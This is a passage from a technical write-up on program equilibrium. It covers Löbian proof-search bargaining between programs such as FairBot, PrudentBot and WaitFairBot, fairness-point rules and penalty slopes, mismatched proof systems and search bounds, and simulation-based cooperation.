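One remedy would be to treat (2,2) as a new fallback and negotiate again over the outcomes that are at least as good for both sides. But if extreme claims can improve a side's result in the second round, each side again has an incentive to make them. Armstrong noted that each side could offer to move towards the middle if the other did, but that this would also allow blackmail. It is also not obvious how to write the second round as a proof search.

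Another commenter suggested giving the leftover to a third party. When Alice and Bob disagree, each gets what the other considers fair and Charlie gets the rest. In return, Alice and Bob get the leftover from Charlie's disputes. This wastes nothing, but it fails if Charlie can secretly pay one of them to exaggerate, or if all three are parties to the same deal.

The same commenter had also proposed accepting an unfair deal with a limited probability. X could accept (11,13) 80% of the time and otherwise defect throughout, which makes Y's expected payoff 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12. Y again gains nothing from its claim, but X's expected payoff is only 10.4, compared with 11 under Armstrong's version.

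### Making insistence costly

Under Armstrong's version, an extreme claim neither helps nor hurts X. One commenter objected that this leaves X's choice of claim arbitrary. A program that breaks ties by picking whatever is worst for the other side would claim as much as possible, and a program with a slight error in its calculations might do the same. X could also threaten to lower its estimate of Y's fair share, since carrying out the threat would not reduce X's own payoff.

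Yudkowsky's original version includes a penalty. A program starts from its fairness point and offers a series of deals, each worse for both sides, such as (100,100), (98,99) and (96,98). The other side loses 1 at each step, so it does best by accepting the first offer.

*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) uses a slope of 0.1 in a Prisoner's Dilemma where each player thinks it should get 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every unit a player falls short of 1.1, it requires the other to fall 0.1 short of 0.8. If both get u, then u = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − u), so each gets about 0.77. With a slope of 0, each would get 0.8.

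With the same slope in the game with P and Q, two programs that each claim their favourite get about 1.89 instead of 2. If Y switches to the even split while X still claims (3,2), Y gets about 1.94, so Y now gains by moderating its claim, though only by about 0.06.

The slope matters more when some programs are pushovers. Yudkowsky replied to Armstrong that without a penalty, a single exploitable program gives all the others a reason to skew their claims about what is fair, and two programs with skewed claims destroy a great deal of value when they meet. Suppose some of X's opponents are pushovers that accept any split X calls fair, and the rest think the even split is fair. By claiming (3,2) rather than the even split, X gains 0.5 from each pushover. Without a slope, X loses nothing against the others, so one pushover is enough to make the claim worthwhile. With a slope of 0.1, X loses about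 0.06 against each of the others, so it comes out ahead only if more than 10% of its opponents are pushovers.

A steeper slope would deter the claim even if there were more pushovers, but more value is lost when two programs honestly disagree. Several commenters therefore preferred a penalty close to zero for programs that can reliably read each other's code. Yudkowsky also warned that the penalty must account for the other side's alternatives. A seller who offers a stubborn buyer half the goods at a lower price imposes no penalty if the buyer can get the other half on the same terms from another seller.

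### Whether to follow the rule at all

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) accepts that the procedure removes bad incentives once both sides have joined, but argues that one side may prefer to stay out. In its example, an AI named Clippy is confident that another, Friendly, will back down from a conflict, and Clippy would lose little if a conflict did happen. If Clippy joins, Friendly no longer has to fear the worst conflict and can risk demanding more, so Clippy stays out. Friendly could commit not to raise its demand if Clippy joins. But to check this, Clippy would have to establish what Friendly would have demanded otherwise, which is harder than verifying an ordinary commitment.

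DiGiovanni and colleagues proved a guarantee that gives a partial answer. Each player gets at least its worst payoff among the efficient outcomes, a floor they call the Pareto meet minimum. In the game with P and Q, this floor is (2,2), the same outcome as under Yudkowsky's rule. *Update for readers*, a forum summary of their paper, notes that Yudkowsky's procedure also secures the floor if everyone uses it, but that he didn't prove that each player would choose to use it.

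Their proof uses programs that state sets of acceptable outcomes, for example all those that give the other player at most a certain amount. Each player then adds some outcomes that improve on what would otherwise have happened but don't raise the other's payoff beyond the floor. The addition can't hurt a player unless the other program responds by accepting less. The summary's author now concedes that this step is questionable. Lukas Finnveden pointed out a flaw in it, and the other side may have a reason to respond by accepting less. One possible repair is to add the outcomes only when the other program doesn't punish the addition, but the author is not very confident that this works.

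Even if the proof can be repaired, the floor can be low. In the coin game where each player must get at least one coin, each player's worst efficient outcome gives it one of the ten coins, so the floor is (1,1). The game with P and Q shows why no higher guarantee is possible. Guaranteeing X more than 2 would rule out Q, and a Y that is confident of getting Q won't agree to that in advance.

### A grid of candidate splits

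To use the rule in a proof search, the programs need a finite list of splits and an order in which to try them. One scheme draws a grid line at each player's payoff from each efficient protocol. In the game with P and Q, the lines are at 2 and 3 for each player. They cross at four points, but (3,3) is impossible, which leaves (3,2), (2,3) and (2,2). A split's grid level is the number of vertical and horizontal lines between it and (0,0), including any it lies on.

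Both programs consider the splits in the same order, with higher grid levels first, and skip any they find unacceptable. They use PA+N to look for agreement on the Nth split, so that each search can rely on the earlier ones having failed.

| Place | Split | Grid level | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3,2) | 3 | Searches in PA+1 | Skips |
| 2 | (2,3) | 3 | Skips | Searches in PA+2 |
| 3 | (2,2) | 2 | Searches in PA+3 | Searches in PA+3 |

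Each of the first two splits fails because one program skips it. PA+3 can prove that both fail, so the two searches for (2,2) form a Löbian circle and both programs carry out (2,2). Each program also counts the split it skips when numbering the rest. If X didn't, and looked for (2,2) in PA+2, Y would still be looking for (2,3) in PA+2, and both would end up with the fallback.

The best split that both programs accept comes before any other they both accept. Suppose X will let Y have at most b and Y will let X have at most a. If each program's claim favours itself, (a,b) is feasible. Every other split that both accept gives at least one program less and neither program more, so it lies on a lower grid level and comes later in the list. The programs therefore can't agree on a split before they reach (a,b). Splits on the same grid level can be listed in any order.

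A finer grid needs more proof levels. In the coin game, suppose the candidates are all the ways to give each player a whole number of coins, at least one, and throw the rest away. Nine splits use all ten coins, eight use nine, seven use eight and six use seven. If X claims 7 coins and Y claims 6, they agree on 4 for X and 3 for Y. That split uses seven coins, so they find it somewhere between PA+25 and PA+30.

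### Replacing the grid with a list of products

In a second scheme, which doesn't need an agreed grid, each program names the payoff it will take, and both get 0 if the two payoffs together are impossible. The programs share a decreasing list of numbers that ends in 0, and each number stands for a product of the two payoffs. On a graph, this product is the area of a rectangle with one corner at (0,0) and the opposite corner at the split.

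Each program also has a fairness curve, which runs from its fairness point down through the worse deals that it would accept. For each number on the list, the program finds the point on its curve with that product. Take the list 6, 4 and 0. X's points are (3,2), (2,2) and (0,0), and Y's are (2,3), (2,2) and (0,0). X then makes these searches, where y is the payoff that Y names:

| System | What X tries to prove | What X names if it succeeds | Result |
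|---|---|---|---|
| PA+1 | y is at most 2, and (9,y) is feasible | 9 | Fails |
| PA+2 | y is at most 2, and (4.5,y) is feasible | 4.5 | Fails |
| PA+3 | y is at most 2, and (3,y) is feasible | 3 | Fails |
| PA+4 | y is at most 2, and (3,y) is feasible | 3 | Fails |
| PA+5 | y is at most 2, and (2,y) is feasible | 2 | Succeeds |

The first three searches are for the case in which both programs are generous. X multiplies its fair share of 3 by 3/1, 3/2 and 3/3, where the numerator is the length of the list, and so tries 9, 4.5 and 3. Nobody can get 9 or 4.5 in this game, and X can get 3 only if Y takes 2, which Y doesn't do at that stage. The last two searches go down X's fairness curve. Y does the same with the roles reversed, and in PA+5 each program proves that the other will name 2.

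With a short list, the programs can lose more payoff than the disagreement requires. If the list were 6, 3 and 0, X's second point would be (1.5,2) and Y's would be (2,1.5). The programs would settle on the lower of the two payoffs for each side, (1.5,1.5). As the list gets finer, the outcome approaches the point where the two fairness curves cross. If the numbers are evenly spaced, the authors have to share only the largest number and the length of the list.

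### Programs that are both too generous

Suppose instead that X thinks (2,3) is fair and Y thinks (3,2) is fair. Each lets the other have up to 3, so both accept P and Q. These two splits share the top grid level, so the programs choose whichever comes first in the order. This gives the two authors a reason to want different orders, and if their programs use different orders, they may not agree.

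A program could avoid this by also refusing any split that gives it more than it considers fair. Only one best split would then be acceptable to both, but any surplus that neither side claims would be wasted. For example, if two people divide a dollar and each insists that the other should have all of it, neither gets any of it under this version of the rule.

The early searches in the scheme with products handle this case better. Suppose the list has five evenly spaced numbers from 6 to 0, and each program considers 2 its fair share. Each then tries 2 times 5/1, 5/2, 5/3, 5/4 and 5/5. The first three amounts are impossible, but the fourth is 2.5, so the programs agree on (2.5, 2.5) in PA+4 and waste nothing. In general, two generous programs each get about the highest feasible multiple of what they considered their fair share.

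### Drawing proposals at random

A third scheme needs no shared order. X's author draws acceptable splits at random, with repetition allowed, giving each split weight eᴷᵘ, where u is X's payoff and K determines how strongly the draw favours high payoffs. Y's author does the same with Y's payoff. Both authors make their draws in advance, so the programs are deterministic. For its Nth draw, X looks for a proof in PA+N that if X carries out its part of the split, so will Y.

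Two programs agree when they draw the same split at the same position in their sequences of draws. With equal values of K, the chance that both draw the split (x,y) is proportional to e to the power K(x + y). Among the splits that both accept, the one that Yudkowsky's rule selects is therefore the most likely match. For example, suppose X draws from (3,2), (2,2) and (1,1), and Y draws from (2,3), (2,2) and (1,1). If K is 1, the first match comes after about 15 draws on average, and it is (2,2) 88% of the time. If K is 3, the first match is (2,2) 99.8% of the time, but it takes about 450 draws on average.

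These figures assume that the programs draw from the same candidates, since two draws from a continuous range would almost never coincide. In a more general version, X looks for a proof that if it does its part, it will get at least the payoff it drew, whatever split Y drew.

The figures also assume that the programs recognise every match, which requires a further condition known as injectivity. An action has to point back to a single proposal. To see what can go wrong, suppose that X and Y only name their own payoffs, and that they have drawn these splits:

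| | PA+1 | PA+2 | PA+3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | (3,2) | (2,2) | (2,2) |
| **Y** | (2,3) | (2,3) | (2,2) |

Both have drawn (2,2) in third place, so they ought to agree on it. The height-by-height calculation gives a different result, with a dash for the fallback:

| | Heights 0 and 1 | Heights 2 and 3 | Height 4 | Height 5 | Height 6 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X names** | 3 | 2 | – | – | – |
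| **Y names** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | – |

At height 2 both programs have reached their second draw. X names 2 because (2,2) requires it, but 2 is also the number Y's search requires from X under (2,3). Y's search therefore still succeeds at height 3, and Y keeps naming 3. By then X is on its third draw, which requires Y to name 2. X's last search fails at height 4, and X has already fallen back by the time Y names 2.

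If the programs named the whole split instead, Y could immediately determine that X was proposing (2,2), not (2,3). Both would move on together and agree in PA+3. Another suggestion is to use when a result becomes provable, so that a program acts on its Nth proposal only if stage N is the first at which it can prove its target payoff. The person who suggested this had not yet tried it.

### Three or more programs

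With more players, a program accepts a split only if no other player gets more than at the program's own fairness point. Each player therefore gets the smallest share that any other player's fairness point gives it. Suppose three programs divide twelve coins, and each one's fairness point gives itself 6 and the others 3 each. Each gets 3, and the other three coins are wasted. If the third program's fairness point gave the first nothing, the first would get nothing, whatever the second's fairness point was.

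With three programs, the grid works as before but has a third direction in which to count lines. The scheme with products also carries over if each program sets a separate limit for each of the others. The scheme needs more information if a program cares about the others' shares in combination. For example, a program might let either of the other two have 3 coins but object if both do. The splits it accepts then have no single best corner, so the programs would have to tell each other in advance which splits they consider fair.

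*Cooperative Oracles* considers any number of players, each with a set of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. It assumes that each player can respond to whatever the others do in a way that keeps the outcome in its own set, and that its acceptable responses vary continuously with what the others do. The paper proves that all the players' sets then share at least one outcome, and that for at least one of the shared outcomes, no other shared outcome is better for every player.

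If there are several such outcomes, the procedure picks one arbitrarily. In one of the post's examples, the second player always cooperates and considers fair any outcome in which it cooperates. The first player objects only to getting less than the second. The procedure could then pick any outcome from mutual cooperation to the first player defecting every time.

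## When the proof systems differ

Programs written separately may use different proof systems. X might search for proofs in PA while Y searches in PA+3 or a system of set theory. The difference usually does no harm if each program has a single proposal, but it matters when one program has to prove that some search fails.

### A core that both systems share

Barasz and colleagues remark that two FairBots with different proof systems still cooperate if the two systems have a suitable common core. The core is a system S that meets three conditions:

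- S obeys Löb's theorem.
- X's system and Y's system both prove everything that S proves.
- S can prove that they do, and can verify what the code of X and Y does.

Suppose X and Y both propose P. As before, □ˣφ and □ʸφ mean that X's system and Y's system prove φ. Let □φ mean that S proves φ. The code of the two programs amounts to A ↔ □ˣB and B ↔ □ʸA, and the argument runs as follows:

1. If S proves B, so does X's system, and X then adopts P. S can verify this, so S proves □B → A.
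2. In the same way, S proves □A → B.
3. These two implications form a Löbian circle in S, so S proves A ∧ B.
4. X's system therefore proves B, and Y's system proves A. Each program finds its proof and adopts P.

If X searches PA+2 and Y searches PA+7, PA can be the core. PA also works if Y searches standard set theory, which proves translations of all of PA's theorems. For step 1, S has to prove that X's system includes S, because Löb's theorem applies only to implications that S itself proves.

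The two systems can even contradict each other. One example is PA+□⊥, which is PA with the added axiom □⊥, meaning that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, it can't refute □⊥, by Gödel's second theorem, so PA+□⊥ is consistent too. But it is unsound, because □⊥ is false. PA+1 has the opposite axiom, ¬□⊥, so no consistent system includes both. Barasz and colleagues point out that a FairBot that searches PA+□⊥ still cooperates with one that searches PA+1. PA proves that both cooperate, and a proof in PA is also a proof in both larger systems.

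Checking by height gives the same result. A search in PA+1 checks every height from 1 upwards. Since □⊥ is true only at height 0, a search in PA+□⊥ checks only that height. The searches have no height in common, but both succeed because the two FairBots cooperate at every height.

### Exploiting an unsound system

That argument doesn't require X's or Y's proof system to be sound. But soundness matters for safety, because FairBot cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, even if that conclusion is false.

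Suppose Y adopts P if and only if PA is inconsistent, so that B ↔ □⊥. If PA is consistent, Y falls back. A FairBot X that searches for proofs in PA+□⊥ has □⊥ as an axiom, so it derives B from Y's code in a couple of lines. X then adopts P and Y does not. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, X would get 0 and Y would get 3. In the game with protocols, both get 0, which is what X would have got by falling back.

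Y's code doesn't have to mention inconsistency. In an earlier example, Y adopted P if it found a proof in PA that X doesn't adopt P, and both programs fell back when X also searched PA. At height 0 every search in PA succeeds, so Y adopts P there. If X is a FairBot that searches PA+□⊥, it checks only height 0, so it adopts P while Y falls back.

X's safety depends only on its own proof system. If that system is sound, X adopts P only when Y does, even if Y's system is unreliable.

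Both of these opponents need an unlimited search or an oracle. Suppose instead that Y searches only for proofs of a contradiction in PA that are at most a billion symbols long. Because the search is limited, PA can prove that Y finds nothing. PA+□⊥ can prove this too, so it can't also prove that Y adopts P unless it is inconsistent. The same reasoning applies to any opponent that halts when it reads X's code. PA can prove each step of the completed run, and so what the opponent did, which means that a consistent system that includes PA can't prove that the opponent did something else. Consistency of FairBot's system is therefore enough to make it safe against such opponents.

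When searches are unlimited, X needs more than consistency but less than full soundness. A commenter on the forum post *Yet More Modal Combat* suggests that the system only has to be right about statements in a class called Δ2. These are the statements a computer could settle if it were allowed to change its answer a finite number of times.

### Levels out of step

Programs that try several proposals at rising proof levels can miss a protocol that both accept if their authors number the levels differently.

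In the table below, X looks for agreement on P in PA+1 and then on Q in PA+2. Y never accepts P. In two rows, Y first tries a third protocol, R, which X never accepts. Each cell gives X's choice and then Y's, with a dash for the fallback.

| Y's searches | Height 0 | Height 1 | Height 2 | Height 3 | Height 4 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q in PA+1 | P, Q | P, Q | Q, – | –, – | –, – |
| Q in PA+3 | P, Q | P, Q | Q, Q | Q, Q | Q, Q |
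| R in PA+1, then Q in PA+2 | P, R | P, R | Q, Q | Q, Q | Q, Q |
| R in PA+2, then Q in PA+3 | P, R | P, R | Q, R | –, Q | –, – |

When Y looks for Q in PA+1, both programs fall back, although Q is acceptable to both. At height 2, X adopts Q instead of P. But Y's search in PA+1 also checks height 1, where X adopts P, so Y falls back. At height 3, X falls back too because Y has.

Y would have to prove in PA+1 that X's earlier search in PA+1 fails, which PA+1 can't do. So although PA+1 is a common core of the two systems in which the programs look for Q, it can't prove that X's code has moved on to Q.

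Y can look for Q in PA+3, one level higher than X uses, without causing a problem. The trouble returns when a search that has to fail uses too high a level. In the last row, X looks for Q in PA+2, but Y gets to Q only after a search for R in PA+2 has failed. X's system can't prove that this search fails, so X gives up at height 3, the same height at which Y gets to Q.

X and Y therefore each need to look for Q in a system stronger than every system in which either program makes an earlier search that has to fail. The two levels for Q can differ, but neither author can check the requirement without knowing how the other's program numbers its searches.

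The same thing can happen in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a single proposal. PrudentBot's second test requires a proof in PA+1 that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and a FairBot that searches PA passes it. A FairBot that searches PA+1 also defects against DefectBot, but only because its search fails, and PA+1 can't prove that the search fails. PrudentBot therefore defects. The FairBot finds no proof that PrudentBot cooperates, so it defects too, and each gets 1 instead of 2. Filan (2026), in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, concludes from PrudentBot that program authors have to coordinate on proof systems, because a program with too strong a system is hard for others to prove things about.

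### Programs that wait

A stronger system sometimes helps, though, and no level is high enough for every opponent. Barasz and colleagues show this with a family of programs called WaitFairBot, one for each number K. WaitFairBot cooperates if two things are true:

- PA+K is consistent.
- PA+K proves that the opponent cooperates with WaitFairBot.

If PA is sound, PA+K is consistent, so WaitFairBot's consistency condition is met and in practice it follows the same rule as a FairBot that searches PA+K. But neither PA+K nor any weaker system in the sequence can prove that the condition is met, so none of them can prove that WaitFairBot cooperates with anyone. WaitFairBot defects against every opponent at heights 0 to K. At each height above K, it cooperates if its opponent has cooperated at every lower height from K up.

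A FairBot that searches PA+n cooperates with WaitFairBot only if n is greater than K. Whatever n its author picks, the FairBot won't cooperate with a WaitFairBot whose K is larger.

Barasz and colleagues extend this to all modal agents, which are programs whose conditions concern only what is provable about the opponent's actions towards the program itself and towards simpler modal agents. FairBot and PrudentBot are both modal agents. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. They sketch the proof in a footnote, and it goes roughly like this for a modal agent M:

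1. M's action against DefectBot settles down as the height grows. Mennen (2017), in *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, uses the same fact, which holds because each boxed statement can change only once. So from some height n onwards, M always defects against DefectBot. Choose K larger than n.
2. Up to height K, WaitFairBot defects against everyone, as DefectBot does. M's action at any height depends only on what happens at lower heights, so up to height K+1 M treats WaitFairBot exactly as it treats DefectBot. In particular, M defects at height K.
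3. At height K+1, WaitFairBot checks what M did at height K, finds that M defected, and defects too. Its checks at all greater heights include height K, so they fail as well.
4. WaitFairBot therefore defects at every height, and M responds as it would to DefectBot.

Two copies of WaitFairBot also defect against each other, because neither cooperates at height K. A program that always cooperates gets WaitFairBot to cooperate, but it scores 0 against DefectBot in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

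Raising a FairBot's level gains it the cooperation of more of the programs that wait, but it also makes the FairBot's refusals harder to prove, which loses the cooperation of any PrudentBot whose second test runs in PA+1. PrudentBot's author can reduce this loss by running that test in a much stronger system, but whichever system the author chooses, PrudentBot will still not cooperate with some FairBots.

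### Needing a success and needing a failure

In all of these cases, a mismatch between proof systems does little harm if a condition requires only that some search succeeds. A proof in a weak system is also a proof in every system that includes it, and any of these systems can check the proof and confirm that the search succeeded. This is why the FairBots in PA+□⊥ and PA+1 agree.

If a condition requires another unlimited proof search to fail, a mismatch between the proof systems can prevent agreement, because only a system stronger than the one searched can prove the failure. Duclaux and colleagues warn against confusing three situations: φ has no proof, ¬φ has a proof, and the system proves that φ has no proof. In a sound system, either of the last two implies the first, but the first can hold without them. A program that has to act on another program's failed search needs the failure to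 be provable.

The program in *Yet More Modal Combat* shows how fragile such conditions are. It uses a weak proof system and a strong one, and cooperates if the strong system proves that its opponent cooperates and the weak system doesn't. Unlike PrudentBot, it doesn't check how the opponent would treat DefectBot, but it is still meant to defect against programs that always cooperate. With PA as the weak system and PA+1 as the strong one, two copies cooperate.

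Against a FairBot that searches PA, however, both programs defect. A commenter on the post explains that the FairBot can't prove that the weak search fails. Giving the FairBot a stronger proof system doesn't help. If the FairBot cooperated, PA could verify the run in which the FairBot found its proof, so the weak search would succeed and the FairBot's opponent would defect.

The post predicts that two programs of this design will cooperate even when their systems differ, as long as their strong systems are strong enough. This fails for some pairs of weak systems, however strong the strong systems are. Suppose U's weak system is PA and V's is PA+1. At height 0 every search succeeds, including the weak ones, so both programs defect. From height 1 onwards U's weak search fails, so U cooperates until its strong search fails and defects at every height after that. So if U cooperates in the end,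 it cooperates at every height from 1 upwards. But then PA+1 proves that U cooperates, so V's weak search succeeds and V defects. Since U cooperates only if it finds a proof that V does, U must defect too, which contradicts the assumption that it cooperates in the end.

### What counts as adopting P

X also has to express "Y adopts P" in the language of its own proof system. This requires a description of how Y's programming language works and which output counts as adopting P. PA can describe the rules of any programming language, so in principle X can handle a Y written in a different one, but X's programmer has to supply those rules.

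Two programs with sound proof systems can still fail to coordinate if they misinterpret each other's outputs. Suppose X returns 1 to adopt P, Y returns 1 to adopt Q, and each looks for a proof that the other returns 1. The Löbian argument still works, so both return 1. X then adopts P, Y adopts Q, and both get 0. The result can be worse in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose Y always defects, which it does by returning 1, but X takes 1 to mean cooperation. X then correctly proves that Y returns 1, wrongly concludes that Y will cooperate, and cooperates itself.

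The common core has to cover this as well. S must be able to express A and B, and X's and Y's systems must translate them the same way. Duclaux and colleagues don't face this difficulty because their programs all share one system, which has a standard sentence for "this program, run on that program's code, plays this action".

### Programs that simulate the other side

Levine reports that proponents of simulation consider it more robust than the Löbian approach. Simulation avoids the problems described so far, because a program that simulates its opponent has no proof system that needs to match the opponent's.

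In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed the simulating program described earlier, which cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. He compared it to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

This program cooperates with a FairBot. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proves it with Löb's theorem. Let X be the FairBot and Y the simulating program, and let B now mean that Y is certain to cooperate:

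1. By X's code, if X's system proves B, then X cooperates.
2. By Y's code, if X cooperates, then Y cooperates too, either outright or by copying X.
3. So X's system proves □B → B, and by Löb's theorem it proves B.
4. X finds the proof and cooperates, and so does Y.

Only one program searches for proofs, so this works whatever the value of n in X's proof system, PA+n. It works even if ε is 0, because Y simulates X but X doesn't simulate Y. If both programs simulated each other, at least one would need a positive ε for the simulations to stop.

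The proof requires X's system to reason about chance. Oesterheld treats a random program as an ordinary program that also receives an endless string of random bits. If ε is 1/32, Y cooperates outright when the first five bits are all 0. X's system only has to consider two cases: strings that start with five zeros and strings that don't.

A program that searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, the other cooperates" also reaches mutual cooperation with the simulating program. It doesn't need Löb's theorem, because Step 2 above is already that proof.

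PrudentBot's conditions are harder to meet, because the simulating program cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore relaxes PrudentBot's second test to require only that the opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. If ε is 0.05 and θ is 0.99, PrudentBot defects and the simulating program cooperates 5% of the time. In Critch's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, PrudentBot then gets 1.1 and the simulating program gets 0.95, instead of 2 each. The relaxed test doesn't need PA+1, because PA can verify that the simulating program defects against DefectBot. That defection results from running DefectBot rather than from a failed proof search.

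If θ is low enough and ε isn't too large, any two of these four kinds of program cooperate and form a program equilibrium. Always defecting against the simulating program earns 1 + 2ε with Critch's payoffs, so ε can be at most 1/2. With Oesterheld's payoffs, the limit is 2/3. The program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself isn't compatible with any of the four.

Oesterheld explains the compatibility by observing that playing the simulating program is like playing a copy of oneself. For the same reason, the compatibility fails with WaitFairBot, which defects against its own copy and so also defects against the simulating program. The simulating program then cooperates only with probability ε.

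### Longer simulations and larger groups

The programs in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* simulate a whole repeated game. In one version, all the programs can read the same random sequence. A simulating program uses it to randomly choose how many earlier rounds to simulate, runs every program in each of those rounds, and then applies a policy to the resulting history. The policy might be to cooperate unless somebody has defected.

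Oesterheld's argument carries over to this policy. A FairBot ignores the random sequence, so it acts the same way in every simulated round. If it cooperates, the history contains no defection, so the simulating program also cooperates, as step 2 requires. The FairBot's system also has to prove that the number of rounds is finite with probability 1. The paper proves that its programs halt against a broad class of opponents, including any program that always halts and never simulates anyone. A FairBot with a search bound is such a program, but the bound must be large enough for it to find the proof.

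The shared sequence matters most when there are three or more players. If three of Oesterheld's simulating programs each run both of the others, each run starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, or 1.9 when ε is 0.05. The simulations then multiply faster than they stop. Replacing one of the three programs with a FairBot solves this without shared randomness. Each simulating program then has only one opponent that starts further simulations, so the average falls to 0.95 and the chain eventually ends. If the FairBot cooperates, so do the other two, and the FairBot can use that fact in the same Löbian argument.

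In the game with protocols, a program that copies its opponent ends up adopting the protocol its opponent proposes. If X is a FairBot that proposes P, and Y adopts P outright with probability ε and otherwise copies X, both adopt P and the payoffs are (3,2). Y's author might instead have Y adopt Q outright with probability ε, but then Y is no longer certain to adopt P, so X finds no proof and falls back. If X accepts a proof that Y adopts P with probability at least 95%, the Löbian argument works again when ε is 0.05, and the average payoffs are 2.85 for X and 1.9 for Y. Favouring Q this way slightly lowers both payoffs, and the programs still adopt P whenever they agree.

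## When the search bounds differ

Two programmers who have never spoken are unlikely to pick the same search bound. When we applied the bounded form of Löb's theorem to two FairBots, both had the bound k. If X instead looks for proofs of up to n symbols and Y for proofs of up to m, both programs still propose P, even if one bound is vastly larger than the other.

Critch proved that programs like these agree once both bounds are large enough, as long as each program searches further when the other's code is longer.

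### An allowance for the other program's length

Let G be an increasing function and ℓ the length of the opponent's code. A program with bound n is G-fair if it adopts P whenever there is a proof of at most n + G(ℓ) symbols that the opponent adopts P. There must also be a single proof in PA that the program does this for every n and every opponent. The programmer chooses n, and the program adds G(ℓ) when it receives the opponent's code.

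By Critch's theorem, if X and Y are both G-fair and G grows fast enough, there is a number r such that both adopt P whenever n and m are greater than r. The threshold r depends on the proof system and on how the two programs work, but not on n or m, so both programs adopt P even if one bound is just above r and the other is a trillion times larger.

"Fast enough" means that G(ℓ) is more than 6f(2^ℓ), where f(k) is the proof length in the assumption of the bounded theorem. If checking a proof takes a fixed number of symbols per symbol checked, f(k) can be a multiple of log k. Then 6f(2^ℓ) is a multiple of ℓ, so the allowance G(ℓ) only has to grow in proportion to the length of the other program's code. With the weaker, degree-16 limit on checking that Duclaux and colleagues proved, f(k) would have to be a power of log k, and G(ℓ) a power of ℓ.

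G-fairness requires a program to adopt P when there is a short enough proof that the other program will adopt it, but also allows it to adopt P for other reasons. A program that always adopts P is G-fair, so G-fairness alone doesn't protect a program from adopting P when the other doesn't. A FairBot with the allowance is G-fair and also never adopts P alone. PrudentBot is not G-fair, because it refuses to cooperate with some opponents that it can prove will cooperate.

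Critch and colleagues describe the idea in terms of legible cooperation, which is cooperation that others can easily verify. Roughly, a G-fair program cooperates with any program that cooperates legibly. FairBot cooperates with programs that cooperate legibly, but not with a program whose code is too tangled to analyse within the bound. Critch and colleagues ask under what conditions a population that contains FairBots would evolve until every program in it is G-fair.

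### From two bounds to one

The bounded theorem covers statements with one number in them, but here n and m vary independently. Critch gets around this with a single statement about all large bounds. Let E[k] be "X and Y both adopt P whenever both bounds exceed k". The proof then goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that E[k] has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, and take any n and m greater than k.
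2. Specialising that proof to n and m gives a proof that Y adopts P. Its length is about f(k) + log n + log m, ignoring constant factors.
3. X searches up to n + G(ℓ). For large k, the n covers f(k) and log n, which are both far smaller than n. Y's code contains the number m, so it has at least about log m symbols, and G(ℓ) covers the rest.
4. X therefore finds the proof and adopts P. By the same reasoning with the roles reversed, so does Y.
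5. This works for all n and m above k, so E[k] is true. PA can carry out the argument for all large k at once, which gives □E[k] → E[k] with the box limited to f(k) symbols.
6. By the bounded theorem, E[k] holds for every k above some threshold. Any such k can serve as r.

The allowance is needed only because of log m, the one part of the proof's length that can outgrow n. Ordinary FairBots without an allowance should therefore agree when their bounds are closer together. For example, suppose we restrict E[k] to pairs in which neither bound exceeds the square of the other. Then log m is at most twice log n, which is well within n. So a billion and a trillion are compatible bounds, if both are above the threshold for such pairs.

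### A number too long to write

Without the allowance, a program can be too weak even to state what it has to prove. In the system of Duclaux and colleagues, a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves. The sentence "Y adopts P" must identify Y's code, which includes the number m.

Suppose n is a million and m is a typical number with ten million binary digits. Very few numbers of that size have short names, such as "2 to the power 9,999,999". With 100 printable characters, there are 10^2,000,000 texts of a million symbols, but there are more than 10^3,000,000 numbers with ten million binary digits, so fewer than one in 10^1,000,000 of these numbers has a name that fits within X's bound.

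X can't write the sentence, so it finds no proof and falls back. Y can write a sentence about X, since n takes only 20 binary digits. But "X adopts P" is now false, so a sound system can't prove it at any length. Y falls back too, and both get 0. Raising m further could only make matters worse.

If the allowance were G(ℓ) = 10ℓ, for example, X would look for proofs of up to 101 million symbols, which is enough to write out m several times.

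No one would choose a bound with ten million digits, since a computer couldn't finish an exhaustive search with a bound of even 20. But the sentence has to identify all of Y's code, and ten million symbols of code is not unusual. Duclaux and colleagues also count an AI model's weights as a program, and a sentence that spelled out billions of weights would need billions of symbols. The allowance covers this case too, because it depends on the length of the whole program.

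Stating the hypothesis differently could shorten the sentence. The proof checker that Critch and colleagues describe receives the opponent's code separately, so a hypothesis can refer to it as "opp". Any proof would still have to use the code, though, and copying the relevant parts into the proof adds symbols.

The allowance also lets Y's author influence how long X searches, for example by padding Y with a billion characters of comments. X still halts, because Y's code is finite. X's author could cap the allowance, but then the theorem's guarantee would not cover programs longer than the cap.

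### Bounds below the threshold

The theorem applies only if both bounds exceed r. If n is too small for X to find a proof, X falls back, and by soundness Y does too, however large m is. The same holds with the roles reversed.

The lengths of the programs set a rough minimum for the length of the proof, because the sentence that X tries to prove has to identify both X's code and Y's. If each program takes 10,000 symbols and has no shorter description, a proof needs at least 20,000 symbols. The allowance depends only on Y's length, but whoever writes X knows its length and can choose n accordingly.

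Between this minimum and r, the two programs might or might not agree, and they might agree at one pair of bounds but not at the next higher pair. This is because raising n by 1 changes X's code, so a proof about the old X is not a proof about the new one.

### Proving that a search finds nothing

So far, each program has acted after a successful search. A program that tries P and then Q adopts Q only after its first search fails, and other programs may need a proof that it failed. Proving that an unlimited search fails requires a system stronger than PA. When the search is limited, PA can prove the failure by checking every text up to the limit, but this proof, called a failure certificate, may be longer than the search limit of the program that needs it.

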